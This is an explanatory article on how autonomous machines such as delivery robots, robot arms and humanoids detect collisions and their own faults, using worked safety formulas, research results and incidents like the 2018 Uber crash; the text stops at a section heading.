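# Putting Collision and Fault Detection First in Autonomous Systems

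## What does it mean for an autonomous machine to put safety first?

An autonomous machine uses sensor readings to decide how to move, without a person steering it from moment to moment. Delivery robots, driverless cars and many spacecraft are examples. Most also have functions that check for collisions and breakdowns and can interrupt the machine's task. Engineers and companies often call this putting safety first. The phrase covers at least four different arrangements, and a machine can have one without the others.

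### The parts, in one delivery robot

A delivery robot has to reach a customer's door, avoid people on the pavement and detect when its brake is failing. Its *task controller* carries out the delivery. This controller is often complex or learned from data, and nobody can check in advance everything it might do. A separate *safety monitor* checks for danger and defects, and can trigger a protective response. One response is to switch the motors to a *backup controller*, a simpler program that does little except stop the robot and keep it stopped. Another is to use a *safety filter*, which changes the task controller's command only as far as safety requires. If the task controller commands 1.5 metres per second and a child is close by, the filter might reduce that to 0.8.

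*Runtime assurance* is the general name for an architecture in which a trusted monitor and response limit an untrusted task controller while the machine operates. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write that such a mechanism must enforce the safety constraints and, where those leave room, keep the command as close as possible to the one the task controller produced. The mechanism does not depend on how the task controller works, so engineers can change the controller without reverifying the mechanism. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the task controller itself.

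The failing brake is a *fault*, meaning a defect in a component, software or data that may cause the system to fail. The robot cannot observe its brake pads directly, but it can compare its predicted stopping time with the measured one. Suppose a model predicts 0.75 seconds and the wheel sensors measure 1.1. The difference is a *residual*, and a large residual suggests a fault, although wet leaves can also lengthen the stop. Someone has to choose the threshold above which the monitor reports a fault. A high threshold may let a bad brake pass, which is a *missed detection*, while a low one makes the robot stop because of wet leaves, which is a *false alarm*. For a given sensor and model, moving the threshold to reduce one error generally increases the other.

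A protective response should end in a *safe state*, a condition in which the machine can remain with acceptably low risk. Rules for driverless vehicles call this a minimal risk condition. For this robot, it usually means standing still at the edge of the pavement. Its designers might also decide that no saving in delivery time can offset any added risk to a pedestrian. This rule is called *strict priority*, or lexicographic ordering, after the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

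If the task controller and the safety monitor both depend on one camera, mud on the lens can disable both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Before the robot goes into service, its makers may have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use, such as daytime deliveries on the pavements of one town.

### Before contact, after contact, and inside the machine

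Collision avoidance happens before contact and includes sensing a pedestrian, predicting her path, and slowing or turning. Collision detection establishes that the machine has touched something. Fault detection monitors the machine's own condition, which matters even on an empty street.

In *Robot Collisions*, a survey mainly about robot arms, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) divide a collision into seven phases. Only the first, avoidance, comes before contact. The other six are detecting the contact, locating it, measuring its force, classifying it (as accidental or intended, for instance), reacting, and deciding whether to resume the task. The authors think avoidance alone can never be enough near people. Humans generally move about ten times as fast as a typical robot with high-ratio gears, so nobody can guarantee that the two will never touch.

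*Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that a delivery robot struck a woman repeatedly. This is only an allegation, but it shows why collision avoidance and collision detection need separate names. Avoidance has already failed when the first blow lands, and preventing a second depends on detecting the collision and reacting to it.

Collisions and faults are harder to tell apart. A push on a robot arm and a weak motor can look alike in the data, since both make a joint move differently from the model's prediction. Haddadin and colleagues trace their detection method to the idea of treating a collision as a fault in the robot's motors.

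Contact is also a narrow measure of harm. *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light on 26 October 2026. A bus driver braked sharply to avoid it, and standing passengers fell. The injured people were inside the bus, where no contact sensor on the robot could detect them. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reports that the robot left before the police arrived. A board member of the city's transport company said police would look into why it drove away.

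### Four meanings of "first"

When someone says that safety comes first in a machine, they may mean any of these:

1. *Built first.* Engineers build and check the safety function before they add task functions.
2. *Run first.* The machine may not move until its safety checks have run and passed.
3. *Authority to override.* When the safety function and the task controller produce conflicting commands, the safety function's command reaches the motors.
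4. *Ranked highest.* Safety stands above the task among the machine's goals, in the extreme case by strict priority.

A safety system can have the authority to override the rest of a machine without being built first. The F-16 had been flying for decades when, in 2014, the US Air Force began fitting it with an automatic system that takes the controls if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

A single command can also remove the safety sensors' authority over a machine. iRobot publishes a specification for programmers who want to control its Roomba robot vacuum cleaner from a computer. In "Safe mode", built-in protections restrict what the programmer can make the robot do. Switching to "Full mode" turns off the protections against driving over a drop and against a wheel losing contact with the floor, as well as those for the internal charger. The sensors are still on the machine, but they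 can no longer stop the wheels.

An Uber test car had passed its checks on the day it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had carried out the regular inspection before setting off, which included the autonomous driving equipment. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But the designers had restricted the software's ability to brake in an emergency, and no hardware inspection would have revealed that as a defect.

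Ranking safety first is different again, because it concerns the machine's goals and not its wiring. A task controller can rank safety first in its calculations and still drive into someone if those calculations are wrong and nothing outside the controller can intervene.

### Brooks's layered robot

A robot that Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s put safety first in one sense but not in others. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes how he divided its software into layers, each responsible for a behaviour. Level 0 avoided contact with objects, level 1 made the robot wander, and level 2 sent it towards distant places that looked reachable. Brooks built level 0 first, debugged it thoroughly and then never altered it. Level 0 had no information about the layers above it and kept running whatever they did.

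Level 0 protected the robot in two ways. A module named Collide read a map of obstacles made from sonar echoes and sent a halt signal if something was directly ahead. Level 0 also treated every detected object as a repulsive force and added up the forces. When the sum became significant, a module named Runaway commanded a turn away from the obstacles. With only this layer running, the robot found a large empty space and sat there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doors.

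Level 1 then added a module named Avoid, which combined the repulsive force with the direction the robot was wandering in. Avoid's output *suppressed* Runaway's, meaning that for a set time Avoid's command replaced Runaway's at the input of the module that turned the robot. A later layer could therefore take over steering from the safety layer, which was built first and never altered. Brooks describes no such suppression of Collide's halt signal, so the lowest layer could still stop the robot while Avoid was steering it.

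Letting Avoid override Runaway was fairly safe in this robot, because Avoid also steered away from obstacles, and did so more cleverly. If a higher layer sent no command in time, the lower layer's commands got through again, so a layer that went silent did little damage. A higher layer that kept sending bad headings could do more, because the architecture let it replace the level 0 command without checking whether the replacement was safer. Thorough debugging of level 0 therefore did not guarantee safe steering while Avoid was active.

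The other two meanings hardly apply. Brooks describes no check that had to pass before the robot could move, and he left out explicit calibration steps because he wanted the processing to calibrate itself all the time. He also gave no goal a permanent top rank. He thought the importance of goals often depends on the situation, and gave the example of a robot inspecting a railway, for which getting off the tracks when a train is coming matters far more than examining the last ten ties.

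Brooks's evidence was modest. The physical robot ran for a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, but he noted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. A fast enough object or enough clutter might still have caused a collision. Collide, Runaway and Avoid all relied on the same ring of twelve sonar sensors, so a sonar fault could have affected all three at once, a common-cause failure.

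### Why detection alone protects nobody

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude and then gave the command to pull up. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times over the radio. These warnings were correct, but they could not move the controls. An automatic system took control, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

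Besides that authority, the system needed enough time for the manoeuvre to work. Hobbs and colleagues make this precise by defining two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state in which the machine is breaking no safety rule. The *safe set* is the smaller set of states within it from which the controller can keep the machine within the rules for all future time. Their example is a car heading towards a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. The car is still in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is already outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent the crash.

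For a machine braking in a straight line towards a fixed obstacle, the boundary of the safe set is easy to write down. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the distance to the obstacle must satisfy

$$d \ge vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If the delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, has a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 0.86 metres to stop. If wear halves the braking force, it needs about 1.43 metres and can no longer stop before hitting a person standing one metre away. A collision monitor that still uses the old deceleration will wrongly calculate that the robot can stop in time, so collision avoidance depends on fault detection.

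Moving obstacles make safety harder to guarantee. In *Guaranteeing Safety in Spatially Situated Agents*, Kohout, Hendler and Musliner (1996) worked out conditions under which a robot is certain to avoid a field of moving objects. The conditions relate the number, size and speed of the obstacles to the robot's top speed. If the robot is too slow for its surroundings, better sensors cannot guarantee its safety.

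The Uber car's radar detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop. At 44 miles per hour, the car had roughly 110 metres left, and a full stop within the software's own braking limits would have taken about 40. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and NTSB investigators found that it discarded the record of her earlier movement each time. Without that record, it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. By the time it registered an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds were left, or little more than 20 metres.

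At this point, the limits on the system's authority to brake took effect. Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system was to alert the operator and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but it was inactive while Uber's software was driving. The remaining protection was the operator, who was looking down until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with failings at Uber contributing, so the braking design only partly explains the crash. Uber later allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

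A machine with the time and authority to respond must also respond safely. Haddadin and colleagues point out that a robot arm that simply stops may pin or block the person it has touched. *SafePR* (2025), a contact-handling method for robots in which several arms share one platform, therefore estimates whether a contact is a collision or a clamping before it selects a reaction. It also has to keep the robot's own arms from striking each other during the reaction.

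On 15 January 2026, a delivery robot operated by the company Coco stopped on a railway crossing in Miami. A vice president of the company told FOX Business, in *SEE IT*, that the robot had suffered a rare hardware failure while crossing. A witness said it had been there for about 15 minutes when a passenger train destroyed it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Brightline train crushes delivery robot stuck on tracks in Miami* (2026). In a letter asking the NTSB about the risk at rail crossings, Congressman Jimmy Patronis noted that no injuries were reported but feared a worse collision next time (Patronis, 2026). The same vice president said in a statement carried by Futurism's *On the Rails* that "safety is always our top priority" and that human "safety pilots" monitor the robots in real time. These are claims about how the company ranks safety and how it detects problems, but the robot also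 needed a way off the rails. If the witness is right about the 15 minutes, there was time to move it. With its hardware broken, however, the robot could only stand still, which is safe in most places but not on a railway crossing.

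## How does a machine detect a collision before and after contact?

A machine can predict a collision from distances and speeds, or detect one after contact from measurements at its joints. Prediction leaves time to stop, but only if the sensors pick up the person early enough. If the cameras and scanners miss the person, the machine can still detect the contact, but it then has only milliseconds to react.

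### Time to collision

*Time to collision* is the distance between two objects divided by the speed at which they are approaching each other. If the delivery robot drives at 1.5 metres per second towards someone standing one metre away, the time to collision is 0.67 seconds. The robot does not have to come to rest within that time, because it covers less ground as it slows. Dividing the braking condition by the speed gives the time it needs:

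$$\frac{d}{v} \ge t + \frac{v}{2a}.$$

This is the reaction time plus half the braking time. With the earlier braking figures, the delivery robot needs 0.575 seconds if its brakes are sound and 0.95 seconds if they are worn.

Time to collision is calculated as if everyone will keep moving as they are now. It is undefined for someone standing next to a stationary robot arm, even though she may reach into the arm's path a moment later. Engineers therefore use a more pessimistic measure for robots that work near people, which allows for the possibility that the person will walk straight at the robot.

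### The protective separation distance

The *protective separation distance* is the smallest gap at which a robot can still stop before it collides with someone entering its workspace, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* defines it. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with workers. ISO has since moved it into a binding annex of its main standard for robot installations, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. It adds up six distances:

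$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops.
- $S_r$ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- $S_s$ is how far the robot travels while braking.
- $C$ is an allowance for intrusion, such as an arm reaching ahead of the body that the sensor has detected.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

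Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in a further 0.3. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.10 metres while reacting and, if it slows evenly, 0.15 metres while braking. With 0.10 metres for intrusion and 0.10 metres for the two position errors together,

$$S_p = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 1.09 \text{ metres}.$$

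The person's walking accounts for more than half of this distance. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it stops sooner, which gives the person less time to approach. If the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second with the same brakes, the required distance falls by 0.40 metres to about 0.69 metres, and 0.24 metres of that reduction comes from the person's travel.

The person's speed is usually assumed, not measured. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) reports that where no sensor measures it, the specification sets it at 1.6 metres per second for distances above half a metre and 2.0 for shorter ones. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) instead uses 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. At that speed, the separation distance includes 18 centimetres for the person's movement while the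 robot reacts and stops. At 1.6 metres per second it would include 37, so the protection depends heavily on nobody reaching in faster than assumed.

Bricher and Müller built a system in which neural networks find people in camera images and the robot slows as they approach. To measure its reaction time, they had the robot controller flash a light bulb in the camera's view and timed how long the robot took to reach a safe speed. They ran this test for 300 seconds with each network. The longest delays came when the bulb flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. Each extra tenth of a second adds 16 centimetres to the distance needed for the person's walking alone, so a slower network needs more space around the robot.

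In return, the networks can tell people from other objects, which ordinary laser scanners cannot. This matters because, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* points out, automated vehicles and other robots also enter a robot's workspace, for example to bring parts. Bricher and Müller cut work cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They present the system as a feasibility study and say it is not certified for use.

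Many installations slow the robot in stages. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while the warning field is empty. As someone crosses that field, the robot's speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance, reaching zero when the person gets to the edge of the protective field.

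*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the separation formula round to give the highest safe speed at a gap $S$:

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - aT - v_h.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $a$ is the robot's deceleration, $T$ is its reaction time, and $C$ is now the sum of all the allowances. With the numbers from the example, the robot may move at 1.0 metre per second when the gap is 1.09 metres and at about 0.5 metres per second when the gap is 0.70 metres. At 0.36 metres it must already be stopped, because the allowances take up 0.20 metres and the person covers the other 0.16 metres before the robot can react.

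*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) points out that assuming a constant walking speed also makes robots stop unnecessarily. The paper's safety filter uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how small the gap would get if the robot made its slowest permissible stop. Of the two versions compared, the one that mostly adjusted the robot's speed along its path had a 63% smaller mean trajectory error and avoided excessive evasive movements.

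The calculation is harder for humanoid robots. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a workspace with a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone breaks it. A humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance controller and on where it is in its stride, so the researchers could only use the longest time they had measured. The robot can also walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side, so they restricted its route and speed. They do not claim the resulting distance is certified.

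### How hard may a robot touch someone?

Some robots have to work within a metre of people to do their job. A second method, *power and force limiting*, allows contact as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits. Hartmann and colleagues describe tables of limits, based on pain thresholds, for 29 regions of the body. Pressure has its own limits because a sharp edge concentrates force on a small area of skin. The standard therefore recommends rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft coverings.

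The limits also depend on whether the robot strikes a body part that is free to recoil (*transient* contact) or clamps it against something (*quasi-static* contact). The 2025 standard requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures, and to assess the risk of contact with the face and head specifically.

A force limit can be converted into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. If all the energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring, the highest permitted speed is

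$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}},$$

where $F_{max}$ is the force limit, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ the effective masses of the robot and the body part. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* uses this formula. As an illustration, take a limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, a robot mass of 4 kilograms and a body mass of 40. The robot may then move at about 0.5 metres per second. If the body part is three times as stiff, the limit drops to about 0.3.

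This calculation covers only the energy of the initial impact. If the motors keep driving the arm forward afterwards, the force can rise well above the limit, especially when the person is against a wall. A robot that allows contact therefore has to detect it.

Bricher and Müller combine separation with force limits. When someone comes too close, their robot keeps working but slows to a speed at which a collision would stay within the limits for the nearest body part. For jobs that need higher speeds, Hartmann and colleagues expect that keeping people at a distance will often remain the better choice.

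### Inferring contact from the joints

A robot arm can detect contact anywhere along its length without touch sensors on its surface. The motor torques and a model of the arm predict how its joints should move. If they move differently, either something outside is pushing on the arm or the model is wrong. The equation of motion is

$$M\ddot{q} + C\dot{q} + g = \tau_m + \tau_{ext}.$$

Here $q$ stands for the joint angles, and dots mark rates of change. $M$ describes the arm's inertia, which changes with its posture. $C\dot{q}$ represents the forces that arise because the joints move together, and $g$ is the torque due to gravity. The right side contains the motor torque $\tau_m$ and the torque from outside contact, $\tau_{ext}$. The equation leaves out friction.

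Solving this for $\tau_{ext}$ requires joint acceleration, but most robots measure only joint position. Calculating acceleration from position means differentiating twice, which amplifies sensor noise. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives this as a reason for using momentum to detect contact on legged robots.

The *momentum observer* is a calculation that needs only positions, velocities and motor torques. It starts from the arm's generalised momentum, $p = M\dot{q}$, whose rate of change is $\dot{p} = M\ddot{q} + \dot{M}\dot{q}$. Substituting the equation of motion, and using the identity $\dot{M} = C + C^T$, removes the acceleration:

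$$\dot{p} = \tau_m + \tau_{ext} + C^T\dot{q} - g.$$

Everything on the right except $\tau_{ext}$ comes from measurements or the model. The observer adds up these known torques over time and compares the total with the arm's actual momentum. The residual $r$ is the difference, multiplied by a gain $K$:

$$r(t) = K\left[p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t \left(\tau_m + C^T\dot{q} - g + r\right)ds\right].$$

Differentiating this and substituting the expression for $\dot{p}$ cancels all the known torques:

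$$\dot{r} = K(\tau_{ext} - r).$$

This is a first-order filter. At each joint, the residual moves towards the outside torque, quickly when the two are far apart and more slowly as they converge. If a constant torque $\tau$ begins at time zero, the residual is

$$r(t) = \tau\left(1 - e^{-Kt}\right).$$

With a gain of 50 per second and a contact torque of 20 newton metres, the residual crosses a threshold of 5 newton metres after about 6 milliseconds and a threshold of 15 newton metres after about 28 milliseconds. With a contact torque of 4 newton metres, the residual would never cross either threshold, however long the contact lasted, so the detector would miss the contact.

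A higher gain makes the observer faster but also lets through more noise. In their 2017 survey, Haddadin and colleagues simulated a robot arm hitting a human head at 2 metres per second and found that near-immediate detection needed a gain of at least 500 per second. On the real arm, noise, model errors and communication delays limited the gain to between 25 and 75 per second.

The arm's flexibility adds a further delay. When the same researchers drove a real arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 metres per second, contact lasted about 10 milliseconds. The estimated outside torque began to rise significantly about 5 milliseconds after the contact force did, halfway through the collision, because the joints and links flexed before the joint sensors registered the blow.

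A simpler method monitors the arm's energy, but it misses some contacts. In one of the survey's experiments, someone pushed on a stationary arm, and the energy signal did not respond until the arm moved again. Another push, at right angles to the arm's motion, produced no response. The momentum observer can detect a push on a stationary arm, so it can also detect a person trapped against one.

Researchers have adapted the observer to other machines. *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026) uses a second-order version for a robot with wheels on its legs, with separate settings for how fast the estimate responds and how strongly it is damped. In *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026), an observer helps detect when each finger of a robot hand touches an object.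 The physical hand also has touch sensors, and it registers contact if either the observer or the sensors detect it. This reduces missed detections, but a false alarm from either source is enough to trigger a response.

### From detection to recovery

In the pipeline that Haddadin and colleagues propose, the detection step compares the residual with a threshold to decide whether a collision has occurred. To set the threshold, they suggest moving the arm through many motions without touching anything, recording the largest residual at each joint and adding a safety margin. In one test they used thresholds of 5% of each joint's maximum torque, which came to 9 newton metres near the base and under 2 at the wrist. These produced no false alarms anywhere in the workspace. When a person blocked the moving arm with a hand, the arm detected the contact and stopped in about 200 milliseconds.

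A force on one link of the arm turns only the joints between that link and the base, so the joint farthest from the base with a residual above its threshold identifies the link that was hit. In the hand-blocking test, the residuals at joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds and those further out did not, which correctly placed the contact on the fourth link. When the researchers hung a one-kilogram weight at six points near the end of the arm, the method located the force with errors of 0.4 to 1.2 centimetres.

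A contact near the base of an arm affects too few joints to be located precisely from their torques. In *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators*, Galbally and Jorda (2018) simulated a four-joint arm moving in a plane. They could locate a contact on the fourth link to within a centimetre. On the second link, many combinations of position and force could produce the same joint torques, and the estimated position moved back and forth along the link.

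After the robot determines the location and force of a contact, it has to classify the contact as accidental or intended, light or severe, and brief or lasting. The correct classification depends on the task and on who is nearby. A wrong classification can lead to further harm, as when a Cruise driverless taxi misjudged its collision with a pedestrian in 2023 and dragged her while pulling over.

Haddadin and colleagues argue that the reaction should run in the lowest layer of the robot's control software because slower layers could not respond in time. Recovery comes last, when the robot resumes its task or abandons it. They describe recovery as a relatively open problem because it requires information about the surroundings. If the contact force has dropped to zero, the joint sensors cannot show whether the person has left or is standing a centimetre away.

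### Stopping, floating and retracting

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested what a robot arm should do in the moments after it hits someone. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008), in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, used a seven-joint arm weighing 14 kilograms, with a torque sensor in every joint. They first drove it at 0.4 metres per second into a sled on a spring, which imitated a human arm and made the impacts repeatable. They compared five reactions:

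| Reaction | What the arm does | Result against the sled |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follows its planned path | Keeps pushing against the spring |
| Stop | Holds the position it had at detection | Loses contact quickly, but the sled swings back and hits it |
| Float | Cancels its own weight and yields to any push | Stays in contact longer; force reaches zero within 400 milliseconds |
| Float with reduced inertia | Also uses its motors to behave like a lighter arm | Almost the same as floating |
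| Retract | Moves away from the estimated force | Withdraws fastest, but the sled hits it again |

None of the reactions reduced the first peak in force, which had passed within 25 milliseconds. They helped afterwards, when an arm that does not react keeps pushing. An arm that stopped or retracted moved only 10 to 12 millimetres. A floating arm travelled further but avoided the abrupt loss of contact. The researchers recommended retracting first and then floating, to combine a quick withdrawal with a gentle response to any further contact.

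The researchers then ran the arm into people who stood relaxed and could not see it coming. Results with people varied too much between impacts to show small differences, so the researchers compared only stopping the arm, letting it float and not reacting. In chest impacts at 0.7 metres per second, the arm detected the collision in about 14 milliseconds. Stopping and floating both kept the force below about 75 newtons and brought it to zero within 100 milliseconds. Without a reaction, the force exceeded 150 newtons, the limit in the 2006 version of the robot standard.

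In impacts with an outstretched arm at 1.5 metres per second, neither reaction reduced the force of the brief initial impact, but both eliminated the force that followed. The researchers tested speeds up to 2.7 metres per second and reported no injuries, but they could not reproduce conditions accurately at that speed.

Hard impacts to the head last only 4 to 10 milliseconds, which is too short for the motors to reverse, so even perfect detection would not have reduced the injury measures. Detection could still help protect the neck, which keeps bending after the first blow. In a test with a dummy at 0.2 metres per second, the neck force kept growing when the arm did not react and fell when the arm floated. To protect the head from the blow, designers have to make the robot lighter, slower or softer, or prevent the contact.

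The results come from one light arm that DLR designed for contact with people, so they give little assurance about a heavy industrial robot. The researchers also considered the 150-newton limit too strict, since an elbow has a 50% risk of fracture only at about 1,780 newtons. But the fracture figure is a weak argument for relaxing the current limits, because they are based on pain thresholds and pain begins well before bones break.

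### What joint torques leave uncertain

The momentum observer detects any torque that its model does not predict, including friction. *Nonlinear Observers*, a set of lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich, points out that an observer working from motor torque can detect only the sum of the contact and friction torques. Friction also changes with load, temperature and time. Placing a torque sensor after the gearbox, as DLR did, keeps the motor's friction out of the calculation but requires a sensor in each joint.

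Even arms with good sensors show errors. In *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026), a seven-joint arm traced the same circle in simulation and in a laboratory, with nothing touching it. A conventional observer performed well in simulation, but on the real arm its output changed substantially with the arm's posture. The paper concludes that this observer cannot reliably replace a force sensor because of friction and unmodelled dynamics.

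An unexpected load also looks like a contact. When Haddadin and colleagues fixed a 2.4-kilogram weight to the end of an arm without updating its model, the observer estimated a steady downward force of about 24 newtons. A person pulling on the arm could have produced the same reading. A robot that picks up an unusually heavy part could therefore register a collision.

Filtering can separate some of these cases. Model errors usually change slowly, while a hard impact changes the torque almost at once. In the 2008 experiments, removing the slow part of the signal let DLR halve the thresholds from 10% to 5% of maximum torque. But this also removes the signal produced when an arm slowly squeezes someone. Haddadin and colleagues suggest running an unfiltered observer in parallel for slow contacts. That observer still needs a threshold large enough to cover the model errors, so a light or cushioned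 contact may trigger it late or not at all.

Clamping is also difficult because a hand caught between two parts of the arm pushes on both at once, and joint sensors alone are not enough to determine several contact forces. The estimated direction of the force may then be wrong, which makes retracting risky. Stopping keeps the hand trapped, while floating at least lets the person push the arm away.

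Workers also touch robots on purpose, to guide or pause them. DLR used the strength of the push to distinguish deliberate contact from accidents. A light push against the direction of travel slowed the arm along its planned path, a stronger one stopped it, and an even stronger one reversed it along the same path. Above a higher threshold, the arm treated the contact as a collision and switched to a reaction such as floating.

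This lets people stop the robot by hand without ending its task, but force only roughly indicates whether a contact is intentional. The arm would treat a gentle accidental contact with someone's face as a request to slow down, and a firm deliberate shove as a collision. Such errors usually do little harm in this design because the arm gives way in both cases.

### Learned detectors and humanoids

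Collisions are harder to detect on a humanoid robot than on an arm bolted to the floor. The ground pushes on the robot's feet with forces that change at every step, and the observer needs accurate values for these forces to distinguish them from a person's push. Few humanoids measure them precisely enough.

In *SixthSense*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to find contacts from joint positions, velocities, motor torques and a motion sensor in the body. They generated 100,000 simulated episodes in which a humanoid stood, walked, lay down or imitated recorded movements while a single force of 12 to 80 newtons acted on it. The network learned to estimate which part of the body the force acted on and how strong it was. In simulation it detected 92% of contacts and gave a false alarm in 0.15% of contact-free frames. A momentum observer detected 93%, with false alarms in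 0.89% of frames, but it used foot forces and other information that the network did not receive.

At 50 frames a second, a rate of 0.15% amounts to four or five falsely flagged frames a minute. Several of these frames may belong to the same alarm, but if every alarm stopped the robot, the interruptions could still be frequent.

The team then tested the network on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. They pressed on its body through a force sensor while it stood, used 24 recordings to adjust the network, and evaluated it on another 288. The network detected 87% of the contacts with a false-positive rate of 0.66%. A simpler network detected 91%, but its false-positive rate was 8.05%. Which network is better depends on what the robot does after an alarm and on the consequences of a missed contact.

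The team measured both rates while the robot stood still. They recorded only 30 collisions with a mannequin while the robot walked, and did not measure their force. The network was also trained on one contact at a time, so it may not work when someone grabs the robot with both hands.

The network's low speed limits it more severely as a collision detector. It runs ten times a second and needs about 50 milliseconds for each calculation, so a contact may go unreported for 150 milliseconds even if the first calculation afterward detects it. DLR's arm detected chest impacts in about 14 milliseconds, and a hard blow to the head is over in 10. The network is better suited to contacts that last, such as a person leaning on the robot or pulling its arm. In a demonstration, the robot stood up when someone pulled its arm.

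Some contacts remain ambiguous however good the network is. A force at a joint, along the axis of its hinge, affects the robot's motion the same way whichever of the two adjoining parts it touches. Chen and colleagues therefore draw repeated samples from the network, and these can place the contact on different parts of the body. For one contact on the walking robot's elbow, 58% of 200 samples placed it on the elbow, 37% on the shoulder and 5% on the wrist. A controller could use that spread to choose a response safe for all three, such as yielding with the whole arm, although the team has not shown that the percentages are accurate probabilities.

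## How does a machine detect its own faults?

A robot arm that detects contact from its joint torques depends on reliable sensors. If one of them develops an offset, the arm may stop when nothing has pushed it or miss a real push.

A machine first *detects* that something is wrong, then *isolates* the component responsible, and then *estimates the severity* of the fault, meaning how much of the component's function remains. Severity matters because a delivery robot that has lost a tenth of its braking force can continue at a lower speed, but one that has lost nine tenths should not drive. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) describes a scheme for detecting, isolating and recovering from faults on the rover of a Japanese mission to Phobos, a moon of Mars. The scheme starts from an exhaustive analysis of possible failures, so that the rover can recognise and correct faults in its locomotion without help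 from Earth.

### Timers, limits and votes

A *watchdog timer* detects software that has stopped running. It is a hardware countdown that the control program must restart at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the timer resets the processor or cuts power to the motors. With a countdown of 100 milliseconds, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels at most 15 centimetres before the timer acts. A watchdog cannot detect a program that sends wrong commands but still restarts the countdown on schedule.

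*Range checks* reject impossible values, such as a wheel speed of 40 metres per second. *Plausibility checks* compare a reading with earlier readings or with known facts about the machine. If a robot's brakes can slow it by only 2 metres per second squared, its speed cannot fall by more than 0.2 metres per second in a tenth of a second. A larger drop means the sensor is wrong or the robot has hit something. A reading that never varies is also suspicious, because working sensors are noisy.

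Designers often require a bad reading to persist before it triggers an alarm. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a monitor for a neural network that steers a simulated aircraft along a runway's centre line. The monitor raises an alarm if the aircraft points more than 10 degrees off course and does not come back to within 8 degrees in about ten seconds. The wait prevents alarms for brief errors that the steering corrects, but it delays the alarm for a real fault by the same amount.

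A machine can detect sensor faults by comparing redundant sensors. If two speed sensors disagree, one of them is faulty, but the machine cannot tell which. With three, it can use the middle value, which a single bad sensor can never push outside the range of the two good readings. This method fails when two sensors go wrong in the same way. If ice blocks two of an aircraft's three airspeed probes, the working probe will look like the faulty one.

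### Residuals and isolation

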